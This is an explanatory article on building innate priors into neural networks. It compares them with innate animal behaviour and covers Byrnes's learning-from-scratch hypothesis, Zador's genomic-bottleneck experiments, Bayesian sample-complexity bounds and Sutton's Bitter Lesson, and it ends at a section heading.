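# Innate priors in artificial learners: building chosen behaviour into systems that learn from scratch

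## What is built in and what is learned

An artificial learner is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from data. A training procedure adjusts the program, example by example, until it does its task well, so nobody writes out the rules it will follow. Innate priors, loosely speaking, are the knowledge, preferences and reactions that designers put in before training starts. For example, a designer might want a household robot to stop whenever a child steps in front of it, without having to wait for training to produce that reaction or trust that it will. Animals have many built-in reactions like this, but it is much less clear how to give one to a machine that forms its own concepts from data.

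The mouse's flight from birds of prey is a well-studied example of innate behaviour. Experimenters show the mouse a dark disk that expands quickly on a screen overhead, as the outline of a diving hawk would, and the mouse runs for shelter or freezes, often the first time it sees the disk. The signal takes a short path through the brain. Nerve cells in the eye connect to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain (the top part of the brainstem), which connects to the periaqueductal gray, a nearby area that launches the run. Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018), in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, recorded from both areas in freely moving mice. Activity in the colliculus rose with the intensity of the threat, while activity in the periaqueductal gray reflected only the decision to flee and the vigour of the escape. The direct connection between the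 two is so weak and unreliable that only strong, sustained firing in the colliculus gets across it, and they suggest that this sets the mouse's threshold for running. According to *The neural circuits of innate fear*, the fastest reactions begin about a quarter of a second after the stimulus, too soon for much central processing.

An artificial neural network at the start of its training is at the other extreme. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The final outputs might be scores for "hawk" and "pigeon". The weights determine what the network does with a given input, and before training the programmer usually sets them at random. If they all started out equal, the units in a layer would all compute the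 same thing and keep changing in the same way during training. With random weights, the untrained network gives a picture of a hawk a high score for "hawk" only by luck.

Training replaces the noise with something useful. Where the right answers are available, the training procedure compares each output with the right one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the change, and repeats this very many times. Where there are no right answers to copy, designers can use a reward, which is a number that scores what the system has just done, such as 1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. The procedure then changes the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The designer supplies the score in advance, so the learner does not have to discover what counts as good.

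### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) defines a system as learning from scratch if its outputs are at first helpful no more often than chance, and improve only through learning within the system's own lifetime. An untrained network fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive, which contains nothing useful to read until somebody writes to it.

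The claim that a system learns from scratch is weaker than the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. Such a system still starts with the machinery for learning, which includes a rule for changing the connections, a rule for turning inputs into outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each part learns. This machinery can be complicated. A brain with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch on Byrnes's definition, as long as each algorithm contributed nothing useful at first.

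Learning from scratch is compatible with innate behaviour. A brain can have fixed circuits alongside parts that learn from scratch, and Byrnes thinks the human brain does, with the fixed circuits mostly in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Learning can also serve an inherited goal. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The young bird tries out sounds, its brainstem scores them, and a system that learns from scratch keeps those that scored well. People would rightly call the adult song innate, although each bird had to learn to sing it.

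Neuroscientists use "plasticity" to mean lasting changes in the brain under specific conditions, which includes far more than learning from scratch. Byrnes cites an experiment by Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive when it keeps winning fights. One connection in the circuit strengthens with each victory, in effect counting the wins. This learning may involve only a single adjustable number, in a circuit whose function was set beforehand. A system that learns from scratch may have millions of adjustable numbers, none with an assigned meaning at the start, and making it larger will probably improve how well it works after training. It is unclear what making the victory counter larger would mean. Byrnes allows that cases in between could exist, but reports that actual examples clearly belong to one category or the other.

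### Where a designer can put something in advance

A designer who wants to influence a learner before it has learned anything has six places to work with.

| Place | What the designer settles there | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Which units connect to which, and what they compute | Layers that apply the same small filter all over an image |
| Starting weights | The stored numbers before the first training step | Random numbers, or weights copied from another trained network |
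| Learning rule | How, when and how fast the weights change | A part that learns quickly at first and slowly later |
| Training signal | The error to reduce or the reward to raise | One point for a won game |
| Training data | Which examples the learner meets, and in what order | Every photograph shown a second time in mirror image |
| Fixed circuit beside the learner | Machinery that training never alters | A bumper switch that cuts the motor |

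Copied weights are a special case because a network that starts with them may be useful at once, and then it no longer learns from scratch. A fixed circuit, by contrast, adds nothing to what the learner has learned. For example, a robot with a bumper switch stops at a wall on its first day, even though the network that steers it still outputs noise.

Real systems usually combine several of these. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented its program AlphaGo Zero as having mastered the board game Go *tabula rasa*, by reinforcement learning without human examples. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, lists what was built into the program. Its convolutional layers apply the same pattern detectors across the whole board, so the network doesn't have to relearn a shape for every place it can occur. A sampling procedure exploited the symmetry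 of the Go board under rotation and reflection. The rules of the game and a tree search that works through moves and countermoves were programmed rather than learned. DeepMind left out the symmetry procedure for chess because rotating a chess position changes it, so the designers had to know about the symmetry of each game before training began.

Marcus writes cognition as a function *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*) of innate algorithms, innate representational formats, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* at a bare minimum, such as a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward. Marcus argues that *a* could not also be zero, based on David Wolpert's 1996 No Free Lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm is best for every problem and each generalises in its own way.

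The next number after 2, 4 and 8 could be 16, if each number doubles the last, or 14, if the steps between numbers grow by two. The data fit both patterns, so a learner that predicts the next number must favour one for reasons that are not in the data. This preference comes from its inductive bias, which is anything in a learner's design that makes it find some patterns more easily than others. A convolutional layer biases a network towards patterns that can appear anywhere in an image, and the choice of learning rule or training data can bias a learner in other ways.

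### Priors and built-in responses

A prior is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities. It consists of the weights a learner gives to the possible answers before seeing any data, and Bayes' rule specifies how those weights should change as data come in.

In an invented example, two learners have to work out whether a new kind of bird is a predator. Predators dive on 80% of their passes and harmless birds on 20%. A pass without a dive therefore has a probability of 0.2 if the bird is a predator and 0.8 if it is harmless, so each such pass divides the odds of "predator" by four. Both learners see the same series of passes without a dive. One starts with a prior of 50% for "predator", or odds of 1 to 1, and the other with 90%, or 9 to 1.

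| Quiet passes seen | "Predator", from a prior of 50% | "Predator", from a prior of 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 69% |
| 2 | 6% | 36% |
| 3 | 2% | 12% |

After one pass, the two learners favour different answers. After two, they favour the same answer again, and after five, even the suspicious learner's probability is below 1%. Its prior was equivalent to about a pass and a half of evidence. So a prior matters most when data are scarce, and enough data will override it unless the designer sets it to exactly 0% or 100%, which no evidence can change.

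The learner also needs a rule that turns probabilities into actions, such as "take cover above 30%". A built-in response needs no probabilities, because the reaction to a given kind of input is fixed before learning begins. The mouse's escape circuit is the model case. An expanding shadow drives the colliculus, which drives the periaqueductal gray, and the mouse runs from its first hawk without having collected any statistics about hawks.

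Such a response can be adjustable. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes cells that inhibit the escape circuit by firing steadily. When the experimenters used light to activate these cells as a threat appeared, the probability of escape fell from 0.88 to 0.13. When they silenced the cells and showed only a faint disk, it rose from 0.28 to 0.78. The connection from seeing to running was there throughout, and the experimenters had moved the threshold for escape. A designer could likewise fix a reaction and leave its sensitivity adjustable, by a learned system or by other means.

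In the bird example, the hypothesis "predator" had a label from the start. A network that learns from scratch has no such label, so a designer who wants to attach a prior or a response to "predator" must first link the concept to the inputs or internal activity that signal it, which is known as the problem of grounding.

### What "innate" means

Many students of behaviour distrust the word "innate", for reasons the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman set out in 1953 in a critique of Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), the early ethologists relied on the deprivation experiment. They might raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species, and if it sang the normal song the next spring, they called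 the song innate. Lehrman replied that the experiment shows only that the bird doesn't need to hear the song, not what the song does depend on, and that calling it "innate" tempts people to stop looking.

Pecking in chicks was one of the disputed examples. Chicks peck so soon after hatching that they seem to have had no time to learn it. The Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, however, traced the peck back to movements that the embryo makes inside the shell. *Zing-Yang Kuo and behavior epigenesis based on animal experiments* (Qian, Chen and Guo, 2018) describes how he opened eggs and watched the embryos without harming them. Lehrman drew on this work, but Beach (1955) called it untenable to treat the chick's pecking as a product of head movements in the egg. Lehrman's argument holds even if Kuo was wrong about pecking, because it concerns what a deprivation experiment can prove.

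Whether a mouse flees from an expanding disk depends partly on its age and what it has seen. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, found that 11 of 12 mice did not flee at 16 days old, soon after their eyes open. By 28 days, the escape rate was 66%. The researchers also kept some young mice in complete darkness for a week from day 21. These mice froze more often and fled on 22% of trials, compared with 54% for mice that spent the week in an identical box with normal lighting. A further week in the light did not by itself raise their escape rate. But among mice that had seen the disk once, straight after the dark week, the rate nearly doubled by the following week, to about 40%.

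Narushima and colleagues conclude that the escape response is not entirely innate and that it needs exposure to visual threats to develop. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes too far, since the mice from the lighted box had never seen the disk either and still fled from it about half the time. Ordinary light seems to be enough for the response to develop in a normal mouse, and encountering a threat mattered only in reversing the effects of the week in the dark.

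Lorenz answered the critics in 1965 by asking what information is innate, rather than what behaviour is. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will later press on the ground, so information about that pressure must already be present. Lorenz attributed this information to natural selection. In his view, the innate part of an animal's fit to its world is the part that doesn't depend on information the animal picks up from its own surroundings.

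In an artificial learner, something is innate, or built in, if the designer fixed it before the first training step. Marcus, who cites a count of more than two dozen meanings of "innate", settles on a similar one, "acquired independently of learning". Francis Galton, who popularised the phrase "nature and nurture" in 1874, drew the line at birth, according to *Synthesis and separation in the history of ‘nature’ and ‘nurture’* (Logan and Johnston, 2007). Kuo's embryos show the problem with using birth as the line, since a chick moves for much of its three weeks in the egg. A program has a definite starting point, and anyone can run it before training to see which reactions it already has. For animals the word has to be looser, covering a reaction to something the animal has not had to learn about, even if the reaction needs light or exercise to mature. The mouse's flight is therefore innate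 in this sense.

By the same test, a reaction that first appears halfway through a network's training is learned, even if the designer chose an architecture and data that made it almost certain to appear. In that case, the designer built in only an inductive bias.

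## How much behaviour genes can specify

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome, and that clever learning accounts for much less of it than AI researchers tend to assume. On this view, the mouse's built-in escape reaction is not an exception in an animal that learns nearly everything else.

Zador's argument starts from how little time animals have to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Artificial networks need far more practice. One system that answers questions about pictures trained on more than ten million question-and-answer pairs, and Zador roughly estimates that a child would have to ask a question every second for a year to collect as many. Zador argues that even a very good algorithm couldn't do much in a few hours, in reply to the many AI researchers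 who infer that animals have some powerful, undiscovered way of learning from unlabelled experience.

He also cites deer mice, in which closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they don't learn this from the mothers who raise them. Other experiences could still matter, as Lehrman objected about deprivation experiments.

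Natural selection should favour innate abilities. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. Learning is useful when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador therefore expects most species to combine innate and learned behaviour. He supports his claim that most behaviour is innate with examples but does not count behaviours, and his argument is strongest for insects and other short-lived animals.

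### The genome is too small for a list of connections

If genes determine behaviour by determining wiring, they must hold enough information to specify that wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording which of the 302 neurons each synapse targets takes log₂ 302, or about 8.2 bits, per synapse, and about 58,000 bits for the whole list. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, each of which can hold 2 bits because it can be any of four letters. The genome therefore has room for the list thousands of times over.

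The same sum for a human comes out very differently.

| | *C. elegans* | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 302 | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses | 7,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Bits to name one target | 8.2 | 37 |
| Bits for the whole list | 5.8 × 10⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bits the genome can hold | 2 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Result | Room for about 3,400 lists | Room for about 1/600,000 of a list |

Zador says the human genome falls at least six orders of magnitude short of specifying the brain's wiring, which rounds the calculated gap up slightly. The calculation itself favours the genome, because it leaves out the strength of each connection and assumes that all human DNA is used to specify the brain. Estimates of how much of that DNA is functional range from about 8%, the share that selection has conserved across mammals, to about 80%, the share with some biochemical activity.

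The human genome cannot contain a wiring diagram, so it must contain rules for producing one. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. A more useful kind of rule refers to the molecules on a neuron's surface, so that one instruction covers every neuron with a given marker. Real brains seem to have this sort of regularity. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* sorts 131,811 neurons of the fruit fly's brain into 8,453 types, or about 16 neurons per type, and cites a successful model of large parts of the fly's visual system that has only 734 free parameters. In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador pose the problem as an exercise in writing a program of about one gigabyte that a single cell could run to build itself into a brain within a year, using a method that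 works for worms, flies, mice and humans. Storing each synapse separately would make the program too large, and letting nerve fibres search blindly for their targets would take too long.

The bit count limits how much arbitrary detail the genes can specify, but a useful reaction may need very little detail. Specifying the connection from the mouse's colliculus to its periaqueductal gray, for instance, involves only two areas, and the number of bits needed doesn't grow with the size of the cortex.

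A contributor to *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that genome size is only a weak constraint, because the genes need not encode whatever the environment reliably supplies. If parents always show their children pictures of bears, every child will end up with a concept of a bear without the genes describing one. The contributor grants that people would normally call this learning, and they would be right, but evolution can still depend on the result. Hiesinger makes a related argument in *The Self-Assembling Brain*, that the information in a brain has to unfold through a process of growth that takes time and energy, and that nothing in the genome depicts the finished product.

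### Growing a large network from a small one

A nearest-neighbour rule produces a grid, which can't perform a specific skill such as spinning a web. Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether compact rules can produce a network with such a skill. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with two networks. The large one, the p-network (for "phenotype"), performs a task. The small one, the g-network (for "genome"), generates the large one's weights.

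Each unit in the large network has a label made of binary digits, which loosely stands for the molecules on a neuron's surface. For a network that reads handwritten digits, each label is ten digits long, and the label of an input unit gives the row and column of its pixel. The small network takes the labels of two units and returns one number, the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected units produces the whole large network. The training goes like this:

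1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to predict those weights from the labels. It has too few parameters to memorise them, so it has to find regularities.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's predictions.
4. Train the large network again from this new starting point, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

At the end, the researchers generate the large network from the small one alone and test it, before any further training, on examples it has never seen. They call its score innate performance. Formally, the aim is to find a genome *G* that minimises

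*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + λ*H*(*G*),

where *E*₀ is the error of the freshly generated network, *H* is the size of the genome, and λ sets how much size counts against it. In practice they chose a size for the small network and then made the error as low as they could.

Two of the tasks were standard tests of image recognition, each with ten categories, so that a random network scores about 10%.

| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
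| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, accuracy fell to 10%, so the skill depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their distribution. The method also worked for learning from reward. On the video game BeamRider, after 492-fold compression, a network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well as a trained one, and it still played well at about 3,500-fold. A much smaller network, compressed 4.9-fold, controlled a simulated running cheetah well from its first attempt.

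Shuvaev and colleagues hoped that squeezing a network in this way would keep what is general and drop what is peculiar to one task. The evidence for this is mixed:

- **Digits to clothing.** Weights generated for handwritten digits gave no help with pictures of shirts and shoes. The network learned somewhat more slowly than one that started at random.
- **Photographs to house numbers.** Weights generated for the photographs helped as much as a direct copy of the trained network, with 92 times fewer parameters to pass on. Transferring only the first layer worked better than copying it: the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start.
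- **Normal to stronger gravity.** Ordinary training often taught the simulated cheetah to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, while the compressed networks ran in the normal way. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered much faster than direct copies.

On the photographs, compression did not make learning any faster. The generated networks started further along the same learning curve.

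These experiments are good evidence that a short description can carry a real skill, but the compression factors range only from about 5 to a few thousand, while a human genome would need several hundred thousand. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label, so the smallest possible g-network grows very slowly. But a g-network that small might not preserve the skill. The procedure also passes on what the large network learned in its "lifetime", which genes do not do. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the net effect resembles ordinary natural selection.

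The designers of a digit-recognition network decide in advance which input unit carries which pixel and which output unit means "7", so a built-in response can be attached to units at known locations. Genes may have similar fixed locations for sense organs and muscles, but not for a concept that forms later at an unpredictable place in the cortex.

### Later work on compact wiring rules

In the 2024 algorithm, a given genome always produces the same network. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, develops a version that includes chance. As *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes it, the genome specifies a distribution for each weight and development draws from it, so individuals differ but still have innate abilities. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) recounts a related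 result from 2022, in which Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities of connection between types of neuron. This was enough to produce networks with some built-in control of movement.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues applied the idea to memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026). Their network reads a string of ones and zeros and reports, for example, whether the last *n* digits contain an odd number of ones. It consists of copies of a single module, and a small network generates the weights that link each module to the next. Lengthening the task barely changed the number of parameters to train, whereas with ordinary training the number grew with every added module. Networks with small modules were also more robust to random damage to their weights. However, the output connections still needed training, so the result is evidence about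 efficient learning and only weakly informative about ability at birth. Some of the small networks were also slow to start learning, depending on their random starting weights.

An animal also has to function while its brain is still growing. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, evolved generators that take the positions of two neurons and the age of the circuit, and return the weight of the connection between the neurons. The circuits steered a simulated animal to follow moving stripes or head towards a light. Generators selected at a single age generally failed at other ages. Selecting them at three ages was often enough for the circuit to work throughout its growth, although its connections changed a great deal.

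*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. But only 65 of the random networks were competent, and the two groups also differed in how their weights were distributed. The study included no other compact encoding for comparison, so the advantage may not come from growth itself.

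### Byrnes's two subsystems

All of this work treats the brain as one network with one set of wiring rules. Byrnes thinks this is a mistake, and criticises Zador for not considering that the cortex might be very different from the brainstem when it comes to learning. He proposes that the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures deep in the forebrain) and the cerebellum (at the back of the brain) all learn from scratch. He defines the cortex broadly enough to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. These areas make up over 90% of the human brain by volume, with about 80% in the cortex and striatum and 10% in the cerebellum. On his view, the hypothalamus and brainstem do not learn from scratch, so they have to produce any useful behaviour an animal shows before it has learned anything.

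In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes names the two parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem contains the species' specific instructions, such as "when cold, get goosebumps". It can act alone, as in the mouse's escape. It also sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem, including rewards that express innate drives. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason a squirrel's cortex and a human's learn such different things.

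Each subsystem has its own sensory processing. Visual signals go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus. Byrnes sees a good reason for this, though some writers consider it clumsy duplication. An escape reaction needs a detector at a known place, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons in a cortex that learns from scratch will come to represent a hawk.

Byrnes's scheme of two subsystems resembles Paul MacLean's "triune brain" theory, in which evolution added a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Neuroscientists have rejected that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all its layers. Byrnes avoids this problem by treating both subsystems as ancient. Even in fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which he thinks learns from scratch, and to a separate area called the lateral horn.

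Zador and Byrnes disagree mainly about the cortex. Genes could specify most of what most animals do even if most of the human brain starts out useless, because brain volume is a poor measure of behaviour. A small brainstem can run many instincts, and the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with Byrnes's cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of the brain in humans but 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

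### Does the cortex start out useless?

Byrnes uses newborns as evidence because their cortex seems to do little. He cites Morton and Johnson, who concluded in 1991 that areas below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do. He also cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond.

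Such findings are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and may also have learned some things in the womb. It is also hard to tell which part of the brain produces a given movement.

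Cortical control could start late because it matures on a schedule set largely by genes, so a late start doesn't show that the cortex learns this role. Innate reactions can also mature late, as the mouse's flight from the expanding disk does.

Another argument is that the tissue of the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, even though the cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. Areas differ in the number and thickness of their layers, but the differences are gradual, as Byrnes would expect from one algorithm with different settings. If a single algorithm does all these jobs, it presumably learned them from different inputs and training signals, much as one type of artificial network can learn to produce text, images or music.

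This depends on a premise that neuroscientists dispute, as Byrnes acknowledges. He reports no consensus about the cerebellum and could find no literature on the question for the striatum. Uniform tissue could also still contain innate content, since two artificial networks with identical architectures and learning rules can start with different weights, one set random and the other useful. Zador cites the same repeating circuit in the cortex as an example of how a small genome could wire a large brain.

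One of Byrnes's arguments is about the granule cells of the cerebellum, which number about 50 billion and make up more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They seem to mix incoming signals in a great many combinations, which gives later neurons a large stock of patterns to draw on. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation. Byrnes thinks that within a cluster of granule cells, it is random which cell connects to which nearby input. If so, no gene can specify what a particular granule cell will signal, and the neurons that receive its output can only learn to use it.

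The best evidence that the connections are random comes from fruit flies, where genetically identical individuals have different connections in the equivalent cells. Byrnes says he is unsure about vertebrates, and his argument there is that the genome is too small to specify 50 billion cells one by one. Random connections also don't always make a network useless before it learns. The stochastic bottleneck networks, and those of Stöckl and colleagues, have built-in abilities even though chance determines their individual connections, because their genomes control the statistics of whole groups of cells. Byrnes's argument does hold for information that depends on exactly which granule cell is firing, but coarser information, such as how active a whole region is, could reach a fixed circuit without any learning.

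Byrnes puts most weight on his own experience of spending years explaining findings in neuroscience and psychology on the assumption that these areas learn from scratch, without hitting a dead end. That experience is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it is hard for other people to check, and supporters of rival theories also find that their theories explain a lot.

### Evolved modules and evolutionary pretraining

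Many evolutionary psychologists, among them Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, hold that the mind contains specialised mechanisms that natural selection shaped to solve particular problems, such as recognising faces or acquiring language. On this view, the cortex has some built-in knowledge. Zador gives supporting examples. Monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them. In humans and other primates, a specific area of the cortex responds selectively to faces, and people with damage there permanently lose some of their ability to process faces. Rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest.

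A defender of learning from scratch has an answer to each of these. The monkeys' preference could come from the brainstem, which Byrnes thinks directs a newborn's attention to faces. A face area could end up in the same place in everyone because the large-scale wiring delivers the same kind of input there. The rat's hippocampus could have an innate tendency to form maps but no innate maps. Zador also describes the scaffolding as innate and the content as learned. These answers are plausible, but they show only that the examples fit both theories. The strongest support for the modular view would be a case in which the cortex itself produces a useful response to something the animal has had no chance to learn about.

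Other researchers compare evolution to pretraining, in which a network is trained on a large body of data and its weights become the starting point for a new task. On this view, the cortex is a learning system that starts with useful settings. The bit count allows this, though it rules out copying an ancestor's cortex synapse by synapse. Zador also makes the comparison, but notes that much less information passes between generations of animals than between networks. The bottleneck experiments show that pretraining can survive heavy compression, at least in small artificial networks.

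Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested a version closer to biology. They let each network in a population train briefly, then chose parents by how well they performed afterwards. The offspring inherited their parent's weights from before the training, with small random changes, so nothing learned was passed on directly. After 2,000 generations, networks evolved to balance a pole could at first keep it up for only about 5 of 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones. Networks evolved to learn facts, such as that a canary can fly, also showed no skill at the start. But after 4,000 generations they needed only 148 rounds of training to master the task, compared with 1,597 for networks without the evolutionary history.

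*eLife* assessed the evidence as incomplete. The networks also evolved and trained on the same set of facts, so the speed-up may not extend to anything else. Even so, the result shows that evolved starting weights can make a network learn much faster without making it useful before training. A cortex like that would still learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition, although many people would call it pretrained. Byrnes rejects the stronger claim that evolution gave the cortex behaviour that works before any learning, and settling that would take experiments on the newborn cortex.

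## Built-in knowledge against general learning

Built-in knowledge reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but it hinders learning wherever the knowledge is wrong. Both effects occur because the weights a prior gives to possible answers add up to 1, so a designer can raise the weight of some answers only by lowering the weight of others. Researchers who want more innate machinery and those who want less can agree on this, but they disagree about how much needing fewer examples matters once data and computing power are plentiful.

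### What a prior saves

A theorem from the late 1990s by the computer scientist David McAllester measures the saving in examples. The learner has to choose among rules, each of which gives an answer for every possible input, and its prior gives each rule *h* a weight *P*(*h*). It sees *m* independent examples from the same source that will later supply the test cases, and picks a rule that gets all of them right. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) states the result, with probability at least 1 − δ,

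error of *h* ≤ (ln 1/*P*(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / *m*.

The error is the fraction of new cases the rule gets wrong, and δ is the allowed chance that the examples were misleading and the guarantee fails.

The proof starts from the probability that a rule with error ε gets all *m* independent examples right, which is (1 − ε)^*m* and therefore at most e^(−ε*m*). If ε equals the right-hand side of the formula, this upper bound equals δ*P*(*h*). The weights *P*(*h*) add up to 1, so summing the bounds over all the rules gives δ. The chance that any rule with error above its limit gets every example right is therefore at most δ.

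Suppose one of the rules is exactly right, and the learner picks the rule with the most weight among those that fit the examples. The right rule always fits, so the learner's choice has at least as much weight as the right rule, and the designer can safely use the right rule's weight in the formula. The table shows how many examples then guarantee an error of at most 0.05, with δ also set to 0.05.

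| Weight on the right rule | Examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 74 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) | 199 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 338 |
| 2⁻³⁰ (about one in a billion) | 476 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Each halving of the prior weight on the right rule adds about 14 examples to the number the learner needs. A designer who makes that rule a million times more likely in advance therefore saves about 277 examples. That is almost nothing for a network trained on millions of photographs, but a great deal for a household robot that has to learn what to do when a child steps in front of it.

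These are guarantees, and a real learner may need fewer examples. It may also need more, because real data contain mistakes that no sensible rule fits. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a version for such data, in which the error on new cases exceeds the error on the examples by at most √((ln 1/*P*(*h*) + ln 1/δ)/(2*m*)). Keeping that gap to 0.05 takes about 2,000 examples when the weight *P*(*h*) is 2⁻¹⁰ and about 4,800 when it is 2⁻³⁰.

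The last row of the table is the serious case, because no evidence can raise a weight of zero. A designer who can't decide between a specialised prior and a general one can avoid it by mixing the two equally. Each rule then keeps at least half the weight it had under either prior, so the mixture needs at most about 14 more examples than whichever prior turns out better.

Wilson argues that designers should generally use what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference that rules nothing out, instead of a hard restriction. He cites 2021 work by Finzi and colleagues on networks with a soft preference for treating an object the same way however it is turned. On molecules, whose properties don't depend on their orientation, these networks often did as well as networks with the symmetry fixed in their design. They did much better where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

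Designers often don't know what prior they have chosen. In experiments for *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, researchers gave small networks random weights 100 million times and recorded which rule each network computed. When the networks had five yes-or-no inputs, one simple rule, whose answers repeat the pattern yes, no, no, yes, never came up. The architecture and the way the researchers drew the weights made that rule unlikely, though nobody had decided that it should be.

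### The Bitter Lesson

The bound counts examples and leaves out computing power, which is central to the best-known argument against building knowledge in. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, rests his case on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. Chess programmers used what people understand about the structure of the game, and speech researchers in the 1970s used facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
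2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress from built-in knowledge levels off, and the knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that puts more computing power into search and learning. Massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Search and self-play did the same for Go about 20 years later, and statistical methods overtook the hand-built ones in speech.

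The bound suggests that built-in knowledge will help early on, at least when the knowledge is right, but it doesn't imply that the knowledge will later get in the way. As long as a bad prior gives the right rule some weight, a fixed number of extra examples will make up for it. Sutton expects a plateau for other reasons. He argues that adding knowledge takes researchers' time away from general methods, and that added knowledge tends to complicate a program until it can't make good use of more computing power. This is plausible for a program with thousands of hand-written rules about chess, but less so for a prior that takes one line to state.

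The historical cases also differ in where the examples came from. With more computing power, a Go program can play as many games against itself as it can use, but more computing power does not produce recordings of speech or encounters between robots and children. A simulator can produce artificial encounters, but only if somebody has first built a good deal of knowledge about children into it. The argument is therefore strongest for games with known rules.

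Sutton says that computer vision researchers have discarded hand-designed features, such as edges, and that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Both are built-in knowledge about images. He still concludes that designers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover the world's complexity for itself, and should leave out simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries.

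### Marcus's list and the case of AlphaZero

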